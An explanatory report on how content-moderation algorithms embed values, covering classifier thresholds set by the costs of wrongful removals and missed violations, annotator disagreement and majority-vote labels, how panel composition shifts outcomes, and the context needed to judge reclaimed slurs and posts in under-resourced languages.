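# Embedding Societal Values in Content-Moderation Algorithms

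## How does automated moderation work, and where do values enter it?

Content moderation means deciding whether a post on an online platform stays up, comes down, carries a label or reaches fewer people. Large platforms receive more posts than any staff could read, so software makes many of these decisions and selects other posts for staff to review. Every decision applies some standard of acceptable speech. People usually set that standard in stages, partly in a published policy and partly in labelling instructions or cut-off numbers that users don't see.

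### A short history

The first automatic moderators were crude filters. On Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web, users fought spam with programs such as Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, which was released by accident in 1993 (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020, *Algorithmic content moderation*). Keyword blacklists block any comment that contains a banned string, even when the string is part of an innocent word, and users soon learn to evade them by misspelling. For images and video, platforms turned to hash-matching. A program reduces a known file to a short fingerprint, then looks for similar fingerprints among new uploads. In the 24 hours after the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, Facebook used this method to block about 1.2 million of at least 1.5 million uploads of the killer's video.

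Matching finds only content that is already in the database. For new posts, platforms need a classifier, a model that assigns a post to a category such as "violates the hate-speech rule", usually with a score. Platforms began using trained classifiers for moderation in about 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. The digital-rights group EFF says the 2020 pandemic reduced the number of human moderators and pushed platforms to rely on automation, which they kept afterwards. The newest tools are large language models, which can follow written instructions. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use such models to get a second opinion on some content. In August 2025, TikTok said it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

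Perspective API, a classifier from the middle period, matters here because researchers have studied it closely. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that gave any comment a "toxicity" score. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and mentions falling demand for a standalone tool.

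### One post, from rule to score

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the fairly standard pipeline for building a trained classifier, based on work at Spotify. Policy staff write a rule and turn it into guidelines. Annotators use the guidelines to label example posts, engineers train a model on the labels, and somebody sets the score at which the system acts. A language model that reads the policy directly can skip the labelled training examples. Suppose that before a local election someone writes on a town forum: "Harbour Party voters are parasites. Run them out of town."

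The forum's rule bans hate speech, meaning attacks on people for belonging to a protected group. Whether a party's voters count as such a group depends on the definition. When the European Commission proposed making hate speech an EU-wide crime, it named race, religion, gender and sexuality, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) note in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a broader definition that included political groups. Their annotators labeled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and marked a German tweet calling Greens vermin as hateful. Political targets made up 66% of the hate speech in the German sample, so a rule that left out politics would classify about two thirds fewer of the same tweets as hate speech.

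The annotation guidelines come next. They have to settle what the rule leaves open, such as whether "run them out of town" is a threat or an idiom. They can also depart from the rule without anyone outside noticing. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and was also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to annotators required only one of these two conditions. A post like the one about the Harbour Party may well draw people in, because hostility towards the other side strongly predicts sharing on Facebook and Twitter. If so, it would fall outside the published definition but still be labelled toxic for rudeness.

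Somebody must also choose which posts the annotators label. A random sample is representative but inefficient, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) estimates that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. Searching by keyword is more efficient, but the resulting data cover the kinds of hate that whoever wrote the keyword list thought of. The Harbour Party post contains no slur, so a search for slurs would miss it, and a classifier trained on the results would have little basis for giving it a high score.

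Tonneau and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on the posts used to test it. They used average precision, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds and reaches 100% for a perfect ranking. The models averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. Those models date from August 2024 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Part of the drop occurs because, when only 0.7% of posts are hateful, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Real platforms face the same problem, but scores from datasets with a high share of hateful posts don't reflect it.

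Developers then usually combine the annotators' labels into a gold label, the single answer that training treats as correct. Tonneau and colleagues used three annotators per tweet and a majority vote. CivilComments, a large set of comments from news sites, had at least ten annotators per comment and counts a comment as toxic if at least half of them said so. If four out of ten annotators think the Harbour Party post breaks the rule, its gold label is "no violation". That label doesn't record the four dissenting votes, even if they all came from members of the group that the post attacks. A forum that required only three votes out of ten would label the same post a violation.

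In training, a program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the gold labels as closely as possible. The written rule affects training only through those labels, so retraining on new labels can change the standard even if the rule does not change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

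Suppose the finished classifier gives the Harbour Party post a score of 0.7.

### Measuring agreement and error

Before they rely on labels, researchers usually check that annotators agree with one another. The raw percentage flatters them, because people who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that annotators actually show with the disagreement that chance would produce from the same pile of labels:

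alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For example, two annotators label ten posts. Both call one post a violation and eight harmless, and they split on the last, so they agree on 90% of posts. Their twenty labels contain three "violations" and seventeen "harmless", and two labels drawn at random from these would differ about 27% of the time (2 × 3 × 17 ÷ (20 × 19)). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.27, or 0.63. If both had called five posts violations and four harmless, and again split on one, they would still have agreed on 90% of posts, but alpha would have been 0.81.

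Tonneau and colleagues told their annotators to follow the guidelines strictly and had them practice in rounds of 100 posts until alpha reached 0.7. That is good evidence that the annotators applied one standard consistently, but alpha doesn't measure whether the standard was a good one.

The classifier itself makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless post that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. If 20 of 1,000 forum posts break the rule and the system removes 25 posts, 15 of which are real violations, it has made ten false positives and five false negatives. Precision is the share of removed posts that were violations, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of violations that the system removed, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 98.5%, but that figure is misleading because a program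 that removed nothing would score 98%.

Wei and colleagues showed the same effect on real data. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million CivilComments posts, of which 5.9% were toxic. Precision was 58% and recall 33%, yet accuracy was nearly 95%. They tie each type of error to a right under EU law. A false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and a false negative leaves discriminatory speech online. Raising the threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall, so choosing a threshold also means choosing between those rights.

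### Where to put the threshold

The choice can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a post violates the rule, W the cost of a wrongful removal, and M the cost of a missed violation. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the post does harm only if it was innocent, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × W. Leaving it up does harm only if it was a violation, so the expected cost of leaving it is p × M. Removal is the cheaper choice when

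(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

If an operator considers a wrongful removal and a missed violation equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the Harbour Party post, which scored 0.7, is removed. If the operator considers a wrongful removal three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75 and the post stays up. The classifier and the score are the same in both cases, and the outcome differs only because of how bad the operator considers each error.

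A standard result in machine learning is that the best threshold for blocking a post depends on the relative costs of wrongful blocks and missed violations. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form and notes that these costs need not be monetary. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) applies the result to decisions at Facebook. In its spam example, a wrongful block counts as ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, so the filter blocks a post only when the probability of spam is at least 0.91. The paper also stresses that wrongful blocks harm the people who post, while missed spam harms readers. Posters would therefore choose a filter that blocks almost nothing, readers would want a much stricter one, and data cannot settle whose interest should weigh more.

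The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how heavily a team weighs each kind of error. A team that removes posts scored above 0.9 is acting as though a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a missed violation, whether or not anyone on the team thought so. Bakalar and colleagues recommend this exercise for systems whose settings were chosen by habit or accident.

All this assumes that the score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for such a dataset, nine in ten posts with that score are violations. On a forum where one post in a hundred breaks the rule, harmless posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so the odds of a violation at that score fall from 9:1 to 9:99, and the true probability is about 8%. (Elkan proves the general version,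 assuming that violations look the same in both places and that harmless posts do too.) An operator who removed posts above 0.9, thinking this was cautious, would be acting as if a missed violation were eleven times worse than a wrongful removal.

Practitioners often set a performance target instead of weighing the harm of each kind of error. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) maximizes recall while keeping precision at least as high as that of human moderators. This target implies a value judgment, because it accepts whatever rate of wrongful removals human moderators already produce. It also averages over all removed posts, so obvious violations can make up for borderline removals that are much less certain. Weighting one kind of error heavily enough can also make a classifier useless. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), once a false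 alarm counted as more than thirty times as bad as a missed act of vandalism, the best threshold on the test data was 1, and the classifier no longer distinguished vandalism from other edits.

### Removal, labels and downranking

Instead of removing a post, a platform can add a warning or downrank it, which means placing it lower in the feed. The same reasoning applies to these actions. Suppose a wrongful removal does 3 units of harm and a missed violation does 1, as in the stricter case above. Suppose also that downranking an innocent post does 0.5 units of harm, and downranking a real violation prevents half the harm. Downranking is then better than doing nothing once the probability of a violation passes 0.5, so the Harbour Party post is downranked. Removal is better than downranking only above about 0.83. Without the option to downrank, the platform would remove posts above 0.75 and leave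 the rest alone. Adding it therefore spares posts between 0.75 and 0.83 from removal, but penalizes posts between 0.5 and 0.75 that would otherwise have been left alone.

Downranking is also where moderation overlaps with feed ranking, the separate process that orders the posts each user sees. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ranking method, in which models predict whether a user will reply, share or react, and a weighted sum of those predictions determines each post's position. Moderation checks whether a post breaks a rule, while ranking gives every post a position whether or not it breaks one. A post can therefore appear lower in a feed because it broke a rule or because its ranking score was low, and its author usually can't tell which. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, downranking a post for a breach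 counts as moderation, because the Act's definition covers measures that affect a post's "availability, visibility, and accessibility".

### Unstated and explicit values

Value embedding means building a standard of what is good or harmful into an algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues argue that feed algorithms already do this, mostly implicitly. Ranking by predicted replies and shares favours each user's own enjoyment and stimulation over effects on society. Moderation algorithms also embed unstated values. Ordinary training maximises accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a team that keeps the default treats the two errors as equally bad without discussing it. Embedding is explicit when people name the value, define it and record how it enters the system, for instance by writing down W and M and the reasons for them.

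People can still disagree about a value after it is written down. If one forum protects party voters and another doesn't, each forum's classifier could match its own gold labels every time, and the two would still label the Harbour Party post in opposite ways. Gorwa and colleagues argued early on that even a perfectly "accurate" classifier of toxic speech has to favour some definitions of offence over others, and so will fall harder on some groups. They see automating moderation as a political choice as well as a technical one, and they worry that good engineering will hide the politics. They compare it to email spam filtering, which now works so well that hardly anyone asks who decided what counts as unsolicited.

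A written ratio for weighing wrongful removals against missed violations is easier to inspect than the habits of thousands of human moderators, and Bakalar and colleagues defend their method by arguing that it makes such trade-offs explicit. This helps the public only if the platform publishes the ratio. The Digital Services Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", which Wei and colleagues criticise as too vague. An accuracy figure of 95% would not show which groups the rule protects or how the platform weighs the two errors.

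## Whose standards does a majority label enforce?

The gold label for the Harbour Party post leaves out the votes of the four annotators who disagreed with the other six. Whether that loses anything depends on why they disagreed.

Annotators who disagree with the majority may have made a mistake, because they were tired or misread the post. In that case the post has a correct label, each vote is an imperfect measurement of it, and majority voting is the right way to find it. If every annotator is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time, and adding more annotators brings the figure closer to 100%.

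The dissenting annotators may instead have noticed something the other six missed. Someone who was followed home during the last campaign for supporting the Harbour Party will probably not read "run them out of town" as an idiom. This kind of disagreement reflects a difference of perspective and holds information about what the post means or does to people. Keeping only the majority label discards that information. A better dataset would keep the separate votes and some record of who cast them.

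All ten annotators may also agree about what the post means and how much it hurts, but disagree about whether a forum should remove hurtful political speech. This is a conflict of values, and the forum's rule then rests on a contested norm, a standard on which informed people disagree even when they agree on the facts. More careful annotators would not resolve the disagreement, and a gold label only records which side had more votes.

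*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. Real datasets mix all three sources. The paper calls treating disagreement as something to clean out of a dataset a gross oversimplification. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites work in which keeping the disagreement improved models and revealed minority views and ambiguities in the labelling task.

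*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) provides the data that later researchers have used most to study this question. The team had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with five ratings per comment. All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of comments. This overstates disagreement on an ordinary feed, because the team deliberately picked more comments of the kind that had split raters in a pilot study. Many of the differences were also small, and ratings were spread widely across the scale on only about 7.5% of comments.

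Some of the disagreement followed a pattern, so it was not all random error. With other traits held constant, the odds that a person called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse as for those who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for people to whom it was not. (Multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises a 30% chance to about 41%.) People who had seen others being attacked online were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had got used to such attacks. These patterns are consistent with differences in either perspective or values. Clearer evidence of a value conflict is that 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and one in ten of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

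### The ceiling on a single answer

If people split 60 to 40 on a post, no single answer can match the opinions of more than 60% of them. Across a set of posts, the highest possible agreement is the average share of people on the larger side. Suppose that people agree completely on 80 posts and split 60 to 40 on another 20. The best answers then match 92% of individual opinions overall, but only 60% on the disputed posts. The usual test doesn't show this limit because it compares the classifier with the gold labels, so a classifier that reproduced every majority vote would score 100%.

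Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, gave an early demonstration of how far scores fall when a test counts everyone's opinion. They did not want to penalize a classifier for annotators' slips, so they first estimated how often annotators contradict themselves. In a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, some annotators had labelled the same comment more than once. Suppose that an annotator departs from their settled opinion with probability f each time. Two answers from that person will differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

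r = 2f(1 − f).

Among comments that 55 to 60% of annotators had called toxic, repeated answers differed about 29% of the time, so f is about 0.18. The observed share of "toxic" votes, s, combines settled opinions with slips in both directions. Solving for the share p whose settled opinion is "toxic" gives

p = (s − f) / (1 − 2f).

Correcting for slips therefore turns a six-to-four vote into an estimated 65 to 35, so slips explain only a little of the split.

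Gordon and colleagues then tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. On the usual test it has a perfect ROC AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Against individual settled opinions, its ROC AUC was 0.73. Its precision was 77% and its recall 49%, so about half of all settled "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority had labeled harmless. For a real model, built to a design popular in Jigsaw's public competition, ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

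The same correction hardly changed the results for tasks with an agreed answer. A classifier that always matched the majority still agreed with 99.7% of settled opinions about which sense of a word a sentence used, and with 91% about what a small photograph showed. For the credibility of news articles, it agreed with 63%. The size of the drop depends on how one estimates labelers' slips. A second method, which needed no repeated labels, put the toxicity score at 0.81 instead of 0.73. The limit comes from the people who gave the labels, so better models than those of 2021 cannot raise it. Predicting the percentage of people who would object does not help either if the platform must still keep or remove the post.

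A different training method might at least do better on the disputed posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the share of votes each label received, so a two-to-one vote counted as two thirds and one third. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to reach a decision.

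All three versions were right on 80 to 83% of the posts where annotators agreed and 55 to 58% of the posts where they disagreed. The version with separate annotators did worst on disputed posts, and its accuracy on those labelled "offensive" was 25%, compared with 45% for standard training. Its confidence was lower when it was wrong, which could help identify posts for human review. Only two of the versions were alternatives to the standard method, which is training on majority labels, although Muhumuza and colleagues describe all three as failed interventions.

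They conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, when people label the posts, for instance by having them rate harm on a five-point scale instead of choosing between "offensive" and "hate speech". The experiment supports this only in part. The test still treated one label per post as correct, so a model scored lower when it agreed with the dissenting annotator, and averaging 106 outputs is close to taking a majority vote again. They also didn't test a new labelling scheme.

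Their check on the "mistake" explanation is more convincing. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues took posts on which the annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and compared pairs who chose different labels. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently noticed the same things in the post but set different thresholds for hate speech. The dataset has three annotators per post and no information about who they were, so it cannot show whether the difference came from their backgrounds or from personal habit.

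### Who sits on the panel

When annotators apply different standards, the label depends on who votes. Suppose that 20% of the forum's annotators are Harbour Party voters, who would each vote to remove the post with probability 0.8, and that everyone else would do so with probability 0.2. An annotator picked at random then votes for removal with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A random panel of five removes the post by majority vote about 19% of the time. A panel of five Harbour Party voters removes it about 94% of the time, and a panel with none of them about 6%.

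The 94% matches the figure for the five annotators who were each right 80% of the time because the arithmetic is the same. Voting amplifies whatever most of the panel leans towards. Bigger panels are therefore better when the lean is towards a correct answer, but when it is towards one group's standard, they enforce that standard more reliably. A random panel of 101 would almost never remove the post. Harbour Party voters are a fifth of the annotators, but they would have to fill half the seats before the average vote reached 0.5.

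Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count*, ran a similar exercise with recorded judgments instead of invented probabilities. They used comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, whose participants had also said whether each comment should be allowed, should be removed or depended on the context. After excluding people with missing answers and some groups too small to simulate, they had 16,221 US respondents and 102,463 comments. Respondents asked for removal in 15% of their judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, far below the 0.7 that Tonneau and colleagues required of their trained annotators, though the surplus of contested comments will have lowered alpha somewhat.

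Chen and Lee first compared people who had judged the same comment, adjusting for age, education and politics. On comments that divided their raters, women asked for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents did so 33% of the time and others 31%. Differences by race were larger. The paper's text gives 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents, though its regression table ranks Black respondents above Asian ones. Women and Asian respondents asked for removal more often than men and White respondents even though they found the comments no more toxic, so a difference in perception alone would not explain the gap.

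In each of 2,000 simulation runs, the researchers drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and used that person's survey answer to decide whether the comment stayed up. They then averaged each group's toxicity ratings of the remaining comments. If a group's average fell from 1.0 to 0.85, they counted the group's protection as 15%.

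Users who resembled the moderators generally received more protection. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. Chen and Lee also modeled four teams on real populations: US adults, people who said they had moderated content, people who had not, and Reddit's moderators, three quarters of whom are men. With the Reddit team, men's protection was 15.0% and women's was 12.1%. With the team that matched the US population, women's protection was 17.5% and men's was 14.9%.

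Black users had the least protection of any racial group with all four teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users had between 9.3% and 11.4%, while everyone else had 14 to 18%. Matching the team to the population did not close these gaps, because it gives each group votes in proportion to its size, and only about 6% of adults in the population survey were LGB. LGB users caught up with others once LGB people made up about 40% of the team. When five people voted on each comment, LGB users needed a share of about 70% to catch up, and Black users caught up with White users at about 60%. Removing any comment that even one of five people flagged widened the LGB gap to between 8 and 16 percentage points.

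Several things limit what one can conclude. The respondents were paid online workers in one country, applying their own standards and not a platform's rules. The teams are simulated, and real moderation includes reports, appeals and second reviews. "Protection" covers only how toxic a group finds what it can still see, so it leaves out the people whose comments disappear. It may not match what the group wants either. Among Black and LGB respondents, the wish to remove a comment rose less steeply with their own toxicity ratings than it did among others. Part of their shortfall may therefore come from comments that they found toxic but would have left up. (Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another.)

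The simulated moderator and the simulated user were also often the same person. Of the comments that Black respondents rated, about three quarters had a rating from only one of them. When that respondent was the moderator, the simulation scored the decision against the respondent's own opinion, which makes moderators look better at protecting their own group. The problem is probably worst for Hispanic respondents, who rated only 12% of the comments. Their protection fell from 26.6% with the representative team to about 15% with the teams that had fewer Hispanic members. Chen and Lee then used a statistical model to fill in the missing decisions, so that people could moderate comments they had never rated. The fall shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points. The gaps for Black and LGB users remained at roughly 4 to 6 points, so that finding is better supported, although the researchers had calibrated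 the model on the same survey answers.

Chen and Lee do not think a representative pool is enough. They favour jury learning, in which operators explicitly choose whose judgments a classifier learns to predict.

### How much people agree

Americans still agree on much about how to handle hate speech. For *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans in December 2023 what they would do with various hateful posts if they ran the platform. The posts varied in the group they attacked (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or White people), who had written them and how severe the language was. Majorities chose removal whichever group the posts attacked, from 54.6% for White people to 60.4% for Black people. Republicans and Democrats both prioritized posts attacking Black people and Jews, and both removed more as the language got worse. The poster's party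 made no difference to either side. The main exception to this agreement was that only Democrats prioritized posts attacking Palestinians over posts attacking White people.

Democrats and Republicans agreed more than they realized. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to remove attacks on White people and Jews.

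The word "illusory" in the title is slightly overstated, however. Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to choose removal for most kinds of post, and 25 points more likely for dehumanizing language. The parties ranked hateful posts similarly but disagreed about where to set the cut-off for removal. A majority label records only which side of the cut-off a post fell on, so it reflects the part they disagree about. Classifiers trained on labels from a mostly Republican panel and a mostly Democratic one would probably rank these posts similarly but remove quite different numbers of them. The survey used short descriptions of posts and left out many common targets, including women, Muslims and LGBTQ people.

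Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, found a similar pattern across ten countries. They showed 13,475 people a post that used the words "filthy animals" and called for someone to be punished, varying whether it attacked the person over ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Support for some action was widespread, and the target made little difference. Support was lower in the United States than in countries such as France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country, people who put preventing harm above free speech were much more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended. The researchers deliberately chose a clear violation, so the result cannot show how far people agree on borderline posts.

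Telling a conflict of values from a difference of perspective requires settling the facts first and seeing whether people still disagree. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) reports such a test, using political misinformation. The researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans invented or mistaken headlines and told them that fact-checkers had established each one was false. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Among Republicans, 65% considered removal censorship, compared with 29% of Democrats.

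Even after being told the facts, participants rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Appel and colleagues therefore looked only at people who agreed that a headline was false. Among them, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The same was true of eight headlines that both parties had judged about equally inaccurate. Whether a headline helped a participant's own party explained little of this gap. Democrats wanted to remove 64% of the false headlines that helped their own side and 75% of the others, while Republicans treated both kinds alike.

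This is good evidence that some disagreement about moderation would remain even if people were better informed, at least for misinformation in the United States in 2021. But these preferences may not be permanent. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats cared more than Republicans about protecting free speech. A panel with the same mix of parties might have produced quite different gold labels then.

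## What does a model need to know beyond the words of a post?

Appel and colleagues told people that the headlines they were judging were false, so that everyone would work from the same facts. Moderators rarely get such information. A post often reaches an annotator or a classifier as text alone, and anyone who judges it has to guess the context. Two people who guess differently about the author may disagree about the post even if they want the same rules. Telling them who wrote it would resolve that disagreement, but others would remain however much they knew.

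### Kinds of context

The speaker's identity matters most for a reclaimed slur, which members of the group it targets use among themselves in a non-hateful way. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) quotes a Spanish tweet whose author reports waking up more gay than on any other day, using a word for "gay" that would be an insult from a hostile stranger. The platform knows which account posted the tweet, but usually not whether its owner is gay. To find out, it would have to ask or guess, and either way it would then hold sensitive information.

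The target of a post can be just as hard to identify. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) cites a researcher working on Tamil who said that "shuttlecock", the badminton term, is also used in India as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. A platform can see whom a post tags or replies to, but somebody has to recognise a target that is only hinted at. This researcher's team relied on feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment to label such posts.

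Audience and preceding conversation are easier to supply, because platforms normally store the thread and know where a post appeared. "Harbour Party voters are parasites" could be a joke in a chat among the party's own volunteers but an attack on a candidate's public page. "Run them out of town" is harmless in reply to a question about what to do with seagulls. Using this information gives models more text to process and annotators more to read. In private groups, it also means that software reads private conversations.

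Communities have different rules, so a satire forum might allow a post that a town forum bans. Platforms have each community's written rules but not its unwritten customs, and a classifier trained on one community's labels needs new labels for another.

The same word can be acceptable in one language or region and offensive in another. Americans call a friend "dawg", but in Kenya the word is disrespectful, according to a Swahili specialist whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed. Platforms usually have a language setting and a rough location, but they also need to pay annotators who know the local usage.

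Every post has a date, but working out what its words meant at the time is harder. Around the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa*, "spots". By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. The researcher who gave this example couldn't get recent or older posts to study the change.

### Reclaimed slurs

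In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of targeted groups to judge three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur. The researchers selected 100 texts for each slur, mostly posts from X, and favoured those that an automatic classifier had scored as highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women through networks for AI researchers. They received 21 completed annotation tasks and held seven interviews, so the results describe a small and unusual group.

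Agreement among the annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures seem to be averages over seven questions, including an optional one on which the annotators hardly agreed at all. They agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question was still only 0.19 to 0.33.

For every post, annotators said twice whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech. They first supposed that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For the n-word and the anti-gay slur, they were generally less willing to report a member's post. Their answer was most likely to change when the post expressed pride in belonging to the group. When they considered the use derogatory, the author's membership made little difference. (Neither of these last two patterns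 was statistically significant.)

Chance and colleagues then measured how closely Perspective API's scores matched the annotators' views. For each post, they took the absolute difference between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective's score for "identity attack". They averaged these differences across posts, so a smaller average means a closer match.

| Slur | Alpha | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
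|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-gay slur | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. It scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher. Its scores for these posts differed from annotators' judgments by 0.14 when the author was an outsider and by 0.42 when the author was a member of the group. The gap of 0.14 is small given how few people voted. If six people judge a post on which the wider group is evenly split, a score of exactly 0.5 will still differ from their vote by 0.16 on average. The gap of 0.42 is much too large to explain this way, so a Black user who writes the word among friends can expect Perspective to treat the post roughly as it would an outsider's.

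Some of Perspective's errors had simpler causes. It gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because the British slang for a cigarette is also an anti-gay slur. It also scored a paraphrased song lyric as an attack. Information about the slang and the song could have prevented these errors.

### Annotators from the group

A common remedy is to hire annotators who belong to the targeted group, which does change the labels. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw harm where members did not in many posts about women, Jews, and Black and LGBTQ+ people, and they more often missed harm in posts about Asians.

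Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating members' labels as the gold standard. A language model they trained on those labels matched members' verdicts on 75.2% of the test posts. The same model matched 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both groups. With 669 test posts, training on members' labels gained only about two posts over training on the majority vote. That difference is too small to be evidence that members' labels alone make a better classifier than mixed ones, even for predicting what members think.

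The low alphas for reclaimed slurs suggest one reason, which is that members don't share a single standard. A majority vote among them would hide their disagreements just as a vote of the general public does. They also don't always agree on who is a member. One trans interviewee did not count the anti-gay slur as theirs to reclaim, telling Chance and colleagues that it belonged to gay men who are not trans. Others described differences between generations and countries. An annotator working on the b-word was uncomfortable judging posts that also contained slurs against groups they did not belong to. Hiring from the group brings in people who know the slang and the history, but the platform still has to decide which members' views count.

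### Services that judge the words alone

Perspective will run until the end of 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and does not directly help existing users move to another service. Other commercial services have made errors similar to Perspective's.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services, Perspective and those from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. On a set of short posts with explicit language, all five wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. On a set of largely machine-written sentences that implied hatred without slurs, Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful ones and Perspective missed 75%. The services relied heavily on words that name groups, such as "black". Google's was the clearest case, flagging 385 of 400 sentences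 about Jewish people when only 200 were hateful. A service that relies on such words removes harmless posts that name a group and misses attacks that don't name one.

Some of these errors come from where the cut-off was set rather than from missing context. On the implied hatred, Perspective's ROC AUC was 0.83, although its accuracy was only 62%. It ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones fairly well but scored most of the hateful ones below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught many more of them without more information about the speaker or the thread. The systems date from 2024, and the providers may have changed them since.

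### Languages that companies neglect

These tests used English. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on harmful content or language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, including some who had worked at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. In these languages, the people and software that handle a post often can't read it properly.

One industry interviewee said their company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects that the moderators did not understand. Companies try to send posts to people who know the language, but their software is poor at identifying languages. It confuses a mixture of Tamil and English with mixtures of English and related Indian languages, and it mistakes Arabic for Farsi or Urdu because they share a script. Another interviewee recalled a social media company that had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

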